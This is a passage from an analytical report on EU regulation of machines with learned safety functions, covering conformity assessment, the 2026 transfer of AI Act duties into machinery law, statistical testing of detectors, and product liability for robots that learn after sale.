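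Both sides can cite recital 55, which exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen detector meets the first half because it can no longer learn. It is doubtful that it meets the second, because nobody programmed it to recognise a person. The German version supports the narrow reading slightly more, since it refers to software incapable of *further* development. All language versions of an EU regulation are equally authentic.

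*Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025), a presentation for the German machine builders' association VDMA, takes neither side. It treats recital 55 as describing one end of a range. The range runs from software that cannot learn and carries out specified functions to software that can learn and whose functions nobody has exhaustively defined, with many gradations possible in between. This describes the problem well, because a person detector frozen after training can't learn, but nobody has exhaustively defined its functions.

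In one of its arguments, Intertek treats a fixed model's response to new patterns as a form of evolved behaviour. This argument is weak because the model applies the same settings to a new image as before, much as a thermometer can register a temperature nobody used when calibrating it. The better argument for the broad reading is that the narrow one would let manufacturers put most trained detectors of their own design into machines without outside assessment.

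Other participants have focused on safety rather than the definition. Test guidance from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers, distinguishes models that stay fixed in use from those that keep learning, which must have no dangerous influence on safety functions. This distinction resembles the narrow reading, but it does not imply that fixed models need no outside assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) has argued that machines with AI in a safety function are high-risk for good reason, without distinguishing fixed models from learning ones.

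The official guide could narrow the disagreement. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) recorded a "wide variety of positions" in the subgroup on AI-powered safety functions. The subgroup's leader, Stefano Boy of Italy, had therefore written a "base" proposal for the other experts' comments. The subgroup planned to meet on 3 June and 3 July to work through the comments and prepare a final draft. In early November the draft still lacked full approval.

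Even a finished chapter of the guide would not bind a court. According to the European Commission's minutes, some member states warned during an April discussion of seat belts that courts would follow the legal text rather than the guide's interpretation.

### The three robots under each reading

The table assumes that the manufacturer has developed the camera system itself and that the robot relies on it to stop for people.

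| Version | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| A, fixed at sale | A notified body assesses the camera system | The manufacturer assesses it alone |
| B, receives retrained models from the maker | A notified body assesses the camera system and, under type-examination, approves each retrained model | Probably the manufacturer alone, because the robot does not change its own model |
| C, keeps learning on site | A notified body assesses the camera system, including how it learns | The same, if what the robot learns forms part of the safety function |

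Version B is a difficult case for the narrow reading. Each of its models is as fixed as Version A's, but images from the robot help train the next one. Someone could argue that the whole arrangement is capable of "evolving" in the sense of recital 55. The word "self" counts against this argument, because an engineer decides when to retrain and whether to release the result.

If Version C is designed so that a fixed detector and a fixed minimum distance ensure that the robot stops, and the robot learns only better routes, its manufacturer can argue on the narrow reading that nothing the robot learns is "ensuring" a safety function. That argument fails on the broad reading, because the fixed detector is itself a trained model. The manufacturer could then avoid point 6 only by using something untrained, such as a laser scanner, to stop the robot. The broad reading therefore encourages manufacturers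 to keep trained models out of safety functions, even where a camera would detect people whom a scanner misses.

While the question remains open, the manufacturer of Version A risks more by going without a certificate than by obtaining one it doesn't need. An unnecessary certificate would lose it time and money, though the tests would remain useful evidence in its technical documentation. But if the certificate turns out to be mandatory, the manufacturer will have skipped a required procedure for every robot it has sold, and authorities could require it to withdraw them. The question also matters under the AI Act, where mandatory outside assessment helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk.

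### The request for a 24-month delay

Four European associations, representing makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials-handling equipment, asked the Commission for more time. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* summarises their first position paper, which asked for points 5 and 6 to be postponed until at least 24 months after the guide's interpretation of them was complete. The associations argued that manufacturers could not confidently choose a software design or a security architecture until the meaning of these points was settled.

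ETUC objected in November 2025, arguing that postponing outside assessment would increase uncertainty and lead to more non-compliant machines. It said assessment by a notified body was crucial to the safe operation of machines that rely on AI for protection.

The associations had a fair complaint, since a company can't easily redesign a detector after learning that it needed a certificate. But their remedy went further than the problem required, because it would have kept the two points from applying before December 2028 even if the guide's AI chapter were complete today. Until then, a manufacturer could have assessed its own embedded detector without an outside body, including one that kept learning on site and that both readings place under point 6.

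By March 2026 the industry had dropped the request and was asking only for a delay to the cybersecurity provisions, in an updated position paper that the expert group published that month. The paper gave no reason for the change. IBF Solutions suggests that the signatories may have hoped to improve their chances by concentrating on one subject. In June 2026 Zoder still described the 24-month request as current. Points 5 and 6 will apply from 20 January 2027 with the rest of Annex I.

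### Standards, assessors and accident data

Most of the resources a notified body would normally use do not yet exist for learned safety functions. The Commission intends to carry most existing machinery standards over to the new regulation. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a report by the construction equipment makers' association CECE, explains that where a standard does not fully cover a new requirement, such as those on AI-based safety functions, the Commission will cite it with a restriction rather than reject it. A manufacturer could then rely on such a standard for the robot's brakes but not for its trained detector. In April 2026 the Commission expected the first citations in the third quarter of that year.

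DIN's *Sicherheit von Maschinen* (2022) is the German edition of an international technical report on what machine learning means for ISO 12100, the basic standard on risk assessment for machinery. But a technical report is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. Standards for the AI Act might help, but Gorenflos López predicted in September 2025 that most of them, then planned for the second half of 2026, would be at least a year late.

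Notified bodies must therefore judge manufacturers' own solutions case by case, and two bodies could reach different conclusions about similar detectors. Manufacturers may also struggle to find a notified body. Member states have been able to designate bodies under the new regulation since January 2024, but the Danish Technological Institute describes itself as one of the few in Europe with approval to type-examine self-evolving safety functions. Zoder also notes a lack of test bodies. The shortage would be much worse under the broad reading, because every trained detector in a safety function would have to go to a notified body. It could be hardest on small and medium-sized companies, which make up about 98% of the sector according to the Council's compromise text. Under the regulation, notified bodies must take such companies' interests into account when they set fees, but companies have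 no guarantee that a body will be available to assess their product.

Type-examination certificates issued under the 2006 directive remain valid until they expire, but they do not cover the new requirements on AI. The European Commission told its expert group that a manufacturer could add a supplementary certificate covering only those requirements, so a notified body would not have to repeat the whole examination.

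The Commission has also ordered a study of accident data to support possible changes to Annex I. The contractor, CSIL, is combining figures from member states, EU statistics on workplace accidents and production, interviews, and a survey of manufacturers and notified bodies. National records are inconsistent and often lack detail, and CSIL could not use the EU's general injury database because its structure was incompatible. The study therefore concentrates on accidents at work. Industry representatives and member states both stressed the need to establish whether the machine itself caused each accident. CSIL was due to present its report at the expert group's next meeting, provisionally planned for 22 October 2026.

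The study may help the Commission decide about saws and presses, but it is unlikely to reveal much about points 5 and 6. Few machines with learned safety functions have been in use for long, and the record of a collision with a robot seldom includes what the robot's detector registered. A low count of such accidents would therefore be weak evidence that the technology is safe. The condition about uncertain risk assessment methods is important because it allows the Commission to keep a technology in Part A before accidents have accumulated.

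### How much testing would prove

Suppose the manufacturer wants to show that the robot has a dangerous failure less than once per million hours. That target is realistic because it is the minimum for performance level d in the machine-safety standard ISO 13849-1, a common requirement for protective functions.

If dangerous failures occur at random at an average rate of *λ* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is exp(−*λT*). For 95% confidence, the trial must be long enough that a robot failing at exactly the target rate would get through it without a failure only 5% of the time. Setting exp(−*λT*) equal to 0.05 gives

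*T* = ln 20/*λ* ≈ 3/*λ*.

With *λ* at one per million hours, *T* is about 3 million hours. One robot running day and night would need 342 years to accumulate them, and a single failure during the test would raise the required total to about 4.7 million hours.

Engineers calculate the failure rate of a conventional control circuit from the known failure rates of its relays, sensors and other parts, instead of running such trials. Nobody has equivalent figures for the parts of a neural network. An article in DGUV Forum (2025), the German accident insurers' magazine, concludes that classical methods cannot rigorously prove that AI systems are safe. These systems are deterministic at their core, but they often appear not to be because tiny changes in conditions affect them.

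Hours are also a poor measure of experience, because a robot in an empty aisle has nobody to detect. If it meets people ten times an hour, one dangerous failure per million hours means one per 10 million encounters, and to show this the manufacturer needs about 30 million encounters without a failure. A test set of 10,000 images is far too small. Even if the detector found every person in it, the manufacturer could claim with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about one in 3,300.

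A second protective measure greatly reduces the testing needed. If a laser scanner misses one person in a thousand, and its misses are independent of the camera's, the pair reaches the target as long as the camera misses no more than one in 10,000. About 30,000 encounters without a miss would show that the camera meets this limit. But the two may not fail independently, since a worker crouching behind a pallet may be invisible to both. A notified body could usefully spend much of its time looking for such shared weaknesses.

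The manufacturer can also pool the experience of many robots. A thousand robots that each work 4,800 hours a year accumulate 3 million hours in about seven and a half months. This total is valid only if all the robots run the same model in similar conditions and somebody notices every dangerous failure, including those where the worker moved away in time. The manufacturer also doesn't have this fleet when it applies for its first certificate. One solution is to run the new model on robots that already stop by other means, without letting it control them, and record what it would have done.

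Pooling works best for Version A. Its thousand robots will have accumulated 24 million hours by the time a five-year certificate expires. If none has had a dangerous failure, that is enough to show a dangerous failure rate below one in 8 million hours. A notified body deciding on renewal would then have far better evidence than it had at the start.

Version B loses much of this advantage. With a new model every three months, a thousand robots accumulate only 1.2 million hours on each, enough to show a rate below one in 400,000 hours. The manufacturer would need about 2,500 robots to reach the target before it replaced the model. The manufacturer can reuse some evidence by testing each new model on recordings of earlier encounters, especially those that earlier models got wrong. These tests can reveal where the new model does worse than earlier ones, but only in situations that the recordings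 include.

Operating hours cannot be pooled across Version C robots, because after a few months no two run the same model. Each robot would need more than 600 years of its own working hours as evidence, and its model could not change during that time. A notified body therefore cannot use operating experience to certify what Version C learns. It can only examine the fixed limits around the learning and whether the robot would still be safe if it learned the worst behaviour those limits allow.

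## The 2026 transfer of AI Act requirements into machinery law

A notified body checks the warehouse robot's camera system against Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, would also have required the body to check the system against the Act's own requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. In July 2026, before those requirements began to apply, the EU dropped this second check and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law.

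### The original design

The Commission proposed the AI Act and the new machinery law together in 2021. Members of the European Parliament later separated them so that the machinery law could enter into force sooner, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs tighten control conditions on AI driven machines*. The AI Act reconnected them in Annex I, which lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A laws, alongside those laws. They apply to products covered by Section B laws, such as cars and aircraft, only through the product laws. The 2024 text of the Act put machinery in Section A.

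The robot's manufacturer would have had to meet two sets of requirements in a single assessment. Article 43 of the AI Act made the AI requirements part of the assessment under machinery law, and other articles let manufacturers add the extra testing, risk management and quality management to their existing procedures. The manufacturer would still have had to reconcile two laws with different definitions, and authorities could have acted against it under either.

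### The move to Section B

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act, did not amend the Machinery Regulation, according to a UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). That assessment concerns Northern Ireland, where EU machinery law still applies. The machinery amendment came later, at short notice, and long remained contentious, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an article by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a deal in May 2026 and the Council gave final approval in June.

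The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted machinery from Section A and added it to Section B. For high-risk AI in machinery, only these parts of the AI Act still apply:

- Article 6(1), which determines whether the AI in a product is high-risk.
- Article 60a, a new provision under which member states may let manufacturers test AI-enabled products in real conditions.
- Articles 102 to 112, which amend other EU laws, deal with AI systems already on the market and provide for reviews of the Act.
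- Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments called regulatory sandboxes, but only to the extent that machinery law has incorporated the high-risk requirements.

This list does not include the AI Act's fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching high-risk duties. Member states set the penalties for breaches of the Machinery Regulation.

### What the Commission must add

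A new paragraph in Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation obliges the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that enters into force unless Parliament or the Council objects. The additions must reflect "the relevant requirements" of Articles 8 to 15 (Chapter III, Section 2), 17, 19, 72 and 73 of the AI Act. They must provide protection consistent with that Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Article 8 of the AI Act is a general duty to comply with the rest of Section 2.

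| AI Act article | What it requires of the company that develops the system |
|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, using experience from its use |
| 10, data governance | Train and test on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible |
| 11, technical documentation | Describe the system so that authorities can judge whether it complies |
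| 12 and 19, logs | Make the system record events automatically, and keep the logs under the company's control for at least six months |
| 13, information for users | Explain the system's accuracy, limitations and proper use |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve suitable performance and resist errors and attacks |
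| 17, quality management | Maintain written procedures for design, data, testing and changes |
| 72, monitoring after sale | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life |
| 73, incident reporting | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them |

Annex III already covers part of this. For example, it requires decision data to be kept for one year, longer than the AI Act's minimum for logs. The rules on data would be a larger change. At present the manufacturer must, where appropriate, describe its training data to the notified body, but no clause requires the data to be representative. Such a clause would let the body reject a camera system trained on too few images of crouching workers without first proving that the system detects them badly.

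Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Version C has such a feedback loop, because its stops prompt staff to make the marks it then learns from.

Articles 17, 72 and 73 are hard to fit into Annex III, because they govern how a company operates, while the annex covers the design and construction of machines. The Commission could convert them into design rules, for instance by requiring the robot to collect performance data, but that would be a weaker duty than having to analyse the data and act on them. The words "relevant" and "reflected" give the Commission some freedom, and the UK memorandum notes that this may let it take account of the machinery sector's features and streamline the rules further. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation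 that follows European work on occupational risks, concludes that the effect of the transfer will depend on the precise content of the delegated act.

The Commission appears not to have published a draft by early December 2026. It had started work by August, according to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), which sets out the position of the trade union confederation ETUC. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another two, so the Commission must send them the act by about 2 April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. If it waits until then and they extend the period, manufacturers might not know until the deadline whether the requirements will take effect.

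### Duties missing from the list

Some of the AI Act duties that the Commission need not transfer have counterparts in machinery law, including those on importers, distributors and corrective action. The Machinery Regulation, which mainly governs the supply of machines, has no counterpart to Article 26, which covers organisations that use high-risk AI. Article 26 would have required the warehouse company to assign competent people to oversee the camera system, to monitor its operation, and to inform workers and their representatives before using it. Workplace safety law still requires the company to inform and train workers about their equipment, but those rules were not written for AI.

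Article 25 is missing too. It requires anyone who supplies a model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access the system's provider will receive. A robot manufacturer that licenses its detector from a software company will not be able to rely on the AI Act when it negotiates this access.

The transfer also affects notified bodies. The AI Act requires bodies that assess high-risk AI to employ people with relevant AI expertise. The 2026 regulation's codes for designating such bodies cover the product laws remaining in Section A, so machinery has no code. A body assessing the robot needs designation only under the Machinery Regulation, whose competence rules are more general.

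### Who must meet the new requirements

The new requirements will cover only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, which sets two conditions. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the listed laws, or be such a product itself. That law must also require the product to undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body.

For the robot, the second condition depends on the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour", which the Machinery Regulation does not define. If the phrase covers only models that can keep changing, Version A's embedded camera system does not need a notified body and is therefore not high-risk. Its manufacturer then does not have to follow the new rules on training data, even though the robot's ability to detect people comes entirely from such data. If the phrase covers every trained model, the manufacturer needs a notified body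 and must also meet the new requirements.

The 2026 amendments left this link in place. They changed three articles of the Machinery Regulation but neither defined the phrase nor altered the lists of products that need outside assessment. Recital 20 implies that a product still counts as requiring outside assessment under Article 6(1) even if, as with the products in Part B, its manufacturer can avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. The recital concerns Section A laws, which no longer include machinery, but the UK memorandum applies the same interpretation to machinery, and the wording of Article 6(1) gives no reason to treat the two sections differently.

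On the narrow reading, detectors are classified differently for reasons unrelated to how badly a worker could be hurt. A frozen detector that stops a circular saw when it finds a hand is high-risk, because the saw is in Part B, but a frozen detector that stops the warehouse robot is not. If the robot's manufacturer buys a separately sold camera instead of developing its own, the camera is probably high-risk, because devices for detecting people are also in Part B.

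A court can decide what "self-evolving" means without consulting the AI Act, so the argument is not strictly circular. It would become circular if authorities decided which models are self-evolving by asking which ones ought to be high-risk. Manufacturers have worried about this kind of influence. The *Joint industry position* warned that a Commission consultation on high-risk AI was likely to affect machines in Part A. The Commission has since consulted on draft guidelines that cover AI in machinery, as ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* describes. Such guidelines can't change the Machinery Regulation's lists, but officials may borrow their examples.

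By revising those lists, the Commission can now also change whether the AI requirements apply. If it moved embedded learned safety systems from Part A to Part B, manufacturers could assess these systems themselves once suitable standards existed, but the AI requirements would still apply. If it removed the category altogether, the robot would no longer need an outside assessment or have to meet the AI requirements.

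Estimates of how many machines the change will affect also depend on the disputed phrase. The UK government expects relatively few to qualify. The Office for Product Safety & Standards' *Follow Up Response from DSC Meeting* (2026) reports that the government found no manufacturer or distributor of such machines in Northern Ireland, and that industry participants thought them rare even globally. The participants' only example, an anecdotal one, was a quarry excavator that learns the landscape and adapts as it changes, which suggests that they had machines like Version C in mind. If frozen person detectors count, the estimate is probably much too low.

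### Two definitions of a safety component

The two laws also define "safety component" differently.

| | Machinery Regulation | Amended AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Must reach the market separately? | Yes | No |
| Main test | It serves a safety function, and its failure endangers people | It serves a safety function, or its failure endangers people or property |
| Can the machine depend on it to operate? | Only if a normal part could replace it | Yes |

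The robot's route planner exists to save time, so it is not a safety component under machinery law. It may be one under the AI Act if a planning error could send the robot somewhere it endangers people. New paragraphs in Article 6 of the Act exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience or performance, but include any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety.

If Version C needs a notified body because its camera system keeps learning, the whole robot might count as a product that requires outside assessment, which would make the route planner high-risk as well. The manufacturer could reasonably argue that the Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment "in respect only of" the learned safety system, but neither law settles whether that argument is correct.

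The new duty in machinery law refers to classification under the AI Act, so the AI Act's definition of "safety component" should determine which systems the duty covers. But the list of AI Act provisions that still apply to machinery omits both that definition and the new paragraphs in Article 6. A court would probably use them anyway, because it cannot apply Article 6(1) without knowing what a safety component is.

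Ståhl and Romani fear that narrowing the definition further could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. The current text gives some protection against this, because a manufacturer can't exclude a braking system by calling it driver assistance if its failure would endanger someone.

### From January 2027 to August 2028

From 20 January 2027, a newly sold robot must meet the current version of the Machinery Regulation's Annex III and, if its camera system counts as self-evolving, pass an assessment by a notified body. The AI Act's high-risk requirements will not apply to it, and the requirements replacing them may not arrive for another 18 months.

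The delay would have been just as long if machinery had stayed in Section A, because the same regulation postponed the high-risk requirements for all products under the AI Act's Annex I from August 2027 to August 2028. But under Section A, the AI Act would have applied automatically on 2 August 2028. Because of the transfer to Section B, if the Commission misses its deadline, the robot's manufacturer will have no equivalent duties until the delegated act applies.

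Until machinery law has its own standards for high-risk AI, products that follow the AI Act standards will be presumed to conform to Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems". Ståhl and Romani describe such standards as a bridge between the two regimes. The presumption's value before the delegated act is doubtful, because Annex III does not yet contain any requirements specifically for high-risk AI systems. A manufacturer could still cite the AI Act standards as evidence of the state of the art, but Ståhl and Romani are right that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

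Machinery standards should eventually draw on the AI Act standards. The European Commission's January 2025 request to the standards bodies covered AI safety features and built on the AI Act standards, according to the *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (European Commission, 2025).

Manufacturers may also lose the AI Act's exception for existing models in August 2028. Under that exception, once one unit of a high-risk system has lawfully reached the market before the relevant date, the company can keep selling unchanged units of the same model without meeting the new requirements. Under machinery law, each unit must meet the requirements that apply when it reaches the market. Unless the delegated act includes a similar exception, the manufacturer of Version A will have to make even an unchanged design meet any new requirements that apply to it.

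### The case for and against separate rules for machinery

The European Union justifies the transfer in recital 42 by the "specific nature" of machinery and the possibility of overlap between the two laws. EUROGIP expects the transfer to let manufacturers avoid assessing an AI safety component under one law and the complete machine under another. At two meetings in Belfast, businesses' main concern was the complexity of complying with both laws, according to the Department for the Economy. FEM, which represents manufacturers of materials-handling equipment, had already called for close coordination with the AI law in its response to the original machinery proposal, to avoid contradictory or overlapping requirements.

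The case for the change is plausible but poorly documented. The AI Act already placed both sets of requirements in one assessment, and recital 37 of the amending regulation describes them as complementary, "without duplicating them". A single legal text should still save manufacturers some work, especially on definitions and records, but nobody appears to have calculated how much. The Commission made no separate impact assessment for the Omnibus, and its supporting analysis accompanied a proposal that did not include the machinery amendment.

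Ståhl and Romani argue that the change puts workers at avoidable risk and needlessly fragments AI safety law. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages. The forklift also keeps no record that could explain the failure. The example shows why records matter, but not that the transfer removed a requirement to keep them. Forklifts are on neither of the Machinery Regulation's lists. If the forklift used a built-in detector that was frozen after training, the narrow reading would have kept it outside the high-risk rules even before the transfer. The example therefore supports the broad reading, or extending the lists, better than it supports the case against the transfer.

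EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), a statement by a network of digital rights organisations, objects on wider grounds. It argues that AI-related harms do not fit neatly into product safety categories, since AI in machinery can affect how fast people work, how tasks are allocated, how workers are monitored and whether they can challenge decisions. It also warns that reopening a law before its safeguards apply encourages companies to treat implementation as a second chance to weaken it.

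The AI Act still resolves part of this objection. Separate software that monitors warehouse workers' performance can be high-risk under another list in the Act, and the requirements for systems on that list apply from 2 December 2027. The difficulty arises when one system handles both safety and monitoring, for example if the robot's learned camera system stops the robot for people and also records which workers most often get in its way. If that system is high-risk as a safety component, then on a literal reading of Article 2(2) it is subject only to the few AI Act provisions that still apply to machinery, which do not include the rules on worker monitoring.

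The Commission could not easily fill this gap by delegated act, because Article 8 allows it to add only "health and safety requirements". The Commission could require the camera to detect workers in wheelchairs as reliably as those on foot, since a worker it misses may be injured. It would have much more trouble justifying a rule on how the warehouse company may use the camera's records to judge its staff.

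## The Product Liability Directive and products that change after sale

A worker injured by the robot can claim under the European Union's Product Liability Directive. The 1985 directive it replaces tied liability to the state of the product when it first went on sale. The new directive keeps that starting point but also holds manufacturers liable for some later defects if they can still change the product.

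### Which products and companies the directive covers

Article 4 defines a product as any movable item and expressly includes software. Software counts whether it is stored on the robot, runs on a remote server or comes as a subscription. The preamble gives AI systems as an example, so the directive covers a trained camera model even though the model consists of numbers rather than written rules.

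The Directive does not treat information as a product. Suppose a company sells the robot's manufacturer a set of badly labelled images as training data, and the manufacturer trains a model on them. An injured worker could sue the manufacturer but could hardly sue the company that sold the images, because they probably count as information and never become part of the robot.

The directive does not cover services in general, but it treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. A server might send the robot a live map of the aisles where people are working. If a mistake in the map makes the robot speed up at the wrong moment, the robot's manufacturer is liable, provided it supplies the map service or has consented to it. Internet access is not such a service, though a robot that becomes dangerous whenever its connection drops may itself be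 defective.

A manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, sells it under their own name or trademark, or develops it for their own use. The manufacturer of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. If the robot's manufacturer licensed its detector from a software company, the worker can claim the full amount from either. The software company is not liable if it proves that the defect is due to the robot's design or to the instructions it received, for example because it built the detector for a camera at chest height and the robot carries the camera at knee height. If volunteers published the detector as free software outside any commercial activity, the manufacturer that builds it into a robot is liable for its defects and the volunteers are not.

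### Which losses count

The worker can recover her medical costs and lost income. She can also claim for pain and suffering, to the extent that national law allows it.

The directive treats property and data differently. Suppose a robot crushes a phone that a woman uses both privately and for work. She can claim for the phone, because Article 6 excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes. She can't claim for a folder of photographs on it that she used partly for work, because any professional use excludes data. Nobody can claim under the directive for the defective robot itself, including a sole trader who owns it.

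Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves create liability under the directive. If the camera system often fails to detect people in wheelchairs, the manufacturer owes compensation to a person the robot hits. A colleague who avoids the aisles because of the risk can claim compensation only if she suffers a medically recognised psychological injury.

### When a product that learns is defective

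Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what a particular worker or her employer expected. A court must consider all the circumstances, including nine that the article lists. One of these, in Article 7(2)(c), is the effect of any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale.

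A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Reasonably foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes by a machine operator who has lost concentration. The manufacturer of Version C therefore gains little by telling staff in the manual to take care when they mark stops as unnecessary.

In *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, Izquierdo Grau (2026) limits point (c) to generative AI, by which he means systems that keep learning from their surroundings. The label is misleading, since many generative models stay fixed after release and a robot that learns to adjust its braking distance is not generative. But the distinction between systems that keep learning and those that don't is sound, and it puts Version C inside point (c) and Version A outside it. Version B does not learn on its own, but an update can give it new features, so point (c) probably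 covers it too. Version A's manufacturer gains little from being outside point (c), because the general test in Article 7(1) still applies.

Recital 32 goes further than the article. Under it, manufacturers "remain liable" for harm done by products built to be capable of unexpected behaviour. On a literal reading, every harmful act a product has learned would be a defect. There is a case for such a rule, because the manufacturer chose to sell a machine whose behaviour it could not fully predict and, unlike the worker, can limit what the machine learns.

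The structure of the directive supports the opposite reading. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot add a rule to it. Article 7 lists the ability to learn as one of several circumstances in assessing whether a product is defective, and the worker still has to prove a defect. The word "remain" also suggests that the recital removes an excuse rather than creating a new ground of liability. Izquierdo Grau reads the recital this way, as saying that a product's autonomous decision neither cancels nor reduces the manufacturer's liability. He adds that learned behaviour is not always unexpected, because training limits what a product is likely to do.

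Two accidents illustrate when learned behaviour should make a robot defective. In the first, Version C has learned a quicker route, and a worker falls from a ladder half a metre in front of it. The learned route helped to cause the injury, but no robot could have stopped in time, and nobody was entitled to expect that it would. In the second, Version C has learned from dismissed stops to ignore crouching people, and it hits a worker whom it would have detected on the day of delivery. This robot is defective because its design allowed learning to remove a protection, and the public may expect manufacturers to design software that prevents hazardous behaviour, as recital 32 recognises.

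For robots sold from 20 January 2027, the worker has a more direct argument. The Machinery Regulation prohibits changes to safety settings, including during learning, that could lead to a hazardous situation. A robot that can learn to ignore people, and has no other safeguard, lacks the safety that the law requires, whatever the public expects. The directive's rules on presumptions also make it easier to rely on such a breach in court.

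### A human, another robot or a better design?

The directive doesn't specify what a court should compare the robot with. Izquierdo Grau reports two views. Atienza Navarro (2025) asks whether the ability to learn substantially reduces risk compared with a human doing the same work. Herbosa Martínez (2024) and Navas Navarro (2022) ask whether the manufacturer could have avoided or reduced the harmful behaviour with a reasonable alternative. A court could also compare the robot with competing products.

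The choice can decide a case. Suppose that people driving trolleys injure 20 workers per million hours, the robot injures five, and a rival robot injures three. Four of the five workers the robot injured were crouching in plain view, where any attentive driver would have seen them. A laser scanner mounted near the floor would have prevented three of those four injuries.

The robot is not defective compared with human drivers overall, because it prevents three-quarters of the injuries, but it is defective in four out of five accidents when each is compared with what a human would have done. Atienza Navarro's test concerns the level of risk, so it points to the overall record. This avoids penalising a machine that makes warehouses safer, but it would also leave victims without compensation for injuries that a cheap scanner could have prevented. Version C could become much more dangerous than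 it was on delivery and still pass, as long as it was safer than a person with a trolley, which is hard to reconcile with recital 32. The comparison will also get harder to make as robots replace the drivers whose accident rates it relies on.

The rival's record isn't enough to prove a defect either, because under Article 7(3) a product is not defective for the sole reason that a better one exists. Without this rule, every manufacturer except the safest would be selling defective robots. The rival may also be safer only because it moves at half the speed. Its record is still useful evidence of what was possible.

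A test based on reasonable alternatives makes the robot defective in the three accidents that the scanner would have prevented. It also suits products that learn, because the alternative can be a limit on what the product may learn, such as a fixed minimum stopping distance. The test partly brings negligence back into a system of strict liability, since someone has to decide which alternatives were reasonable and at what cost. But it applies to the product and not to the manufacturer's conduct, so a manufacturer that had carefully considered a scanner and honestly thought it useless would still be liable.

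The directive's wording favours this test. Recital 32 concerns how manufacturers design software and algorithms, and Article 7 does not mention human performance. Human ability should still count as evidence. If an ordinary driver would have seen the worker, the manufacturer needs a good explanation of why its robot could not.

People's expectations of new technology also differ. Pazos Castro (2025), whom Izquierdo Grau cites, notes that some users judge a product by older technology and are content with any learning at all, while others feel unprotected if the product does not improve. A court that judges by the expectations of the public at large can disregard both extremes, but it must still work out what the public may expect of a robot that few people have worked beside.

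### One suspected flaw in many units

Sometimes a claimant knows only that her product belongs to a series with a suspected flaw. The Court of Justice faced this problem in *Boston Scientific*, a 2015 case under the old directive. According to Reuters' *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* (2015), the German importer of certain pacemakers told doctors in 2005 that a seal might degrade and drain the battery too early, and advised them to consider replacing the devices. Health insurance funds then sought the cost of the operations.

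The Court held that if products in the same series have a potential defect, a court may classify all of them as defective without proof that a particular unit has it. The Court reasoned, in a passage quoted in Sanchez-Graells's *Don't skip a beat*, that patients who depend on such devices are particularly vulnerable and so may expect particularly high safety, and that the devices could cause abnormally serious damage. The compensation covered the replacement surgery. The case also concerned implanted defibrillators, for which the importer had recommended only switching off a magnetic switch, and the Court left national judges to decide whether that was enough to overcome the defect.

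Lawyers immediately disagreed about how widely the ruling applied. West (2015), in *Defective Products*, read it as limited to products with peculiar functions, vulnerable users and an abnormally high potential for damage. The law firm Hunton thought the ruling's broad language suggested that it covered all products, and regretted this. Bergkamp (2015), in *Is There a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test?*, complained that the Court had avoided the difficult issues. Sanchez-Graells feared that manufacturers would pass the cost on and price out poorer patients.

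The new directive supports a middle position. Recital 30 gives life-sustaining medical devices only as an example of products with especially high safety expectations, so the rule can extend beyond medicine. But the recital requires another product in the series to be "already proven to be defective", whereas the Court had accepted a potential defect.

A warehouse robot can kill, but a worker can step out of its way, unlike a patient with a pacemaker, so a court could reasonably decide either to extend *Boston Scientific* to the robots or not to. The decision hardly matters for a flaw in Version A's model, because every unit runs an identical copy and proof that the model overlooks crouching people applies to all thousand robots. *Boston Scientific* would be more useful for a physical fault, such as a lens that clouds over in some units.

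Version B robots form a series only while they run the same model. Version C robots diverge, so evidence that one has learned to ignore crouching workers does not show that another has. They share a learning procedure, however, so a claimant could argue that every one of them has a potential defect because each could learn the same thing. That argument goes beyond the ruling but would be a natural extension of it.

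The part of the ruling on surgery costs would rarely help with a suspect robot, because the patients needed an operation to remove the danger, whereas replacing a robot injures nobody. The warehouse company would have to pay for the replacement itself or recover the cost under its contract.

### How long the manufacturer stays in control

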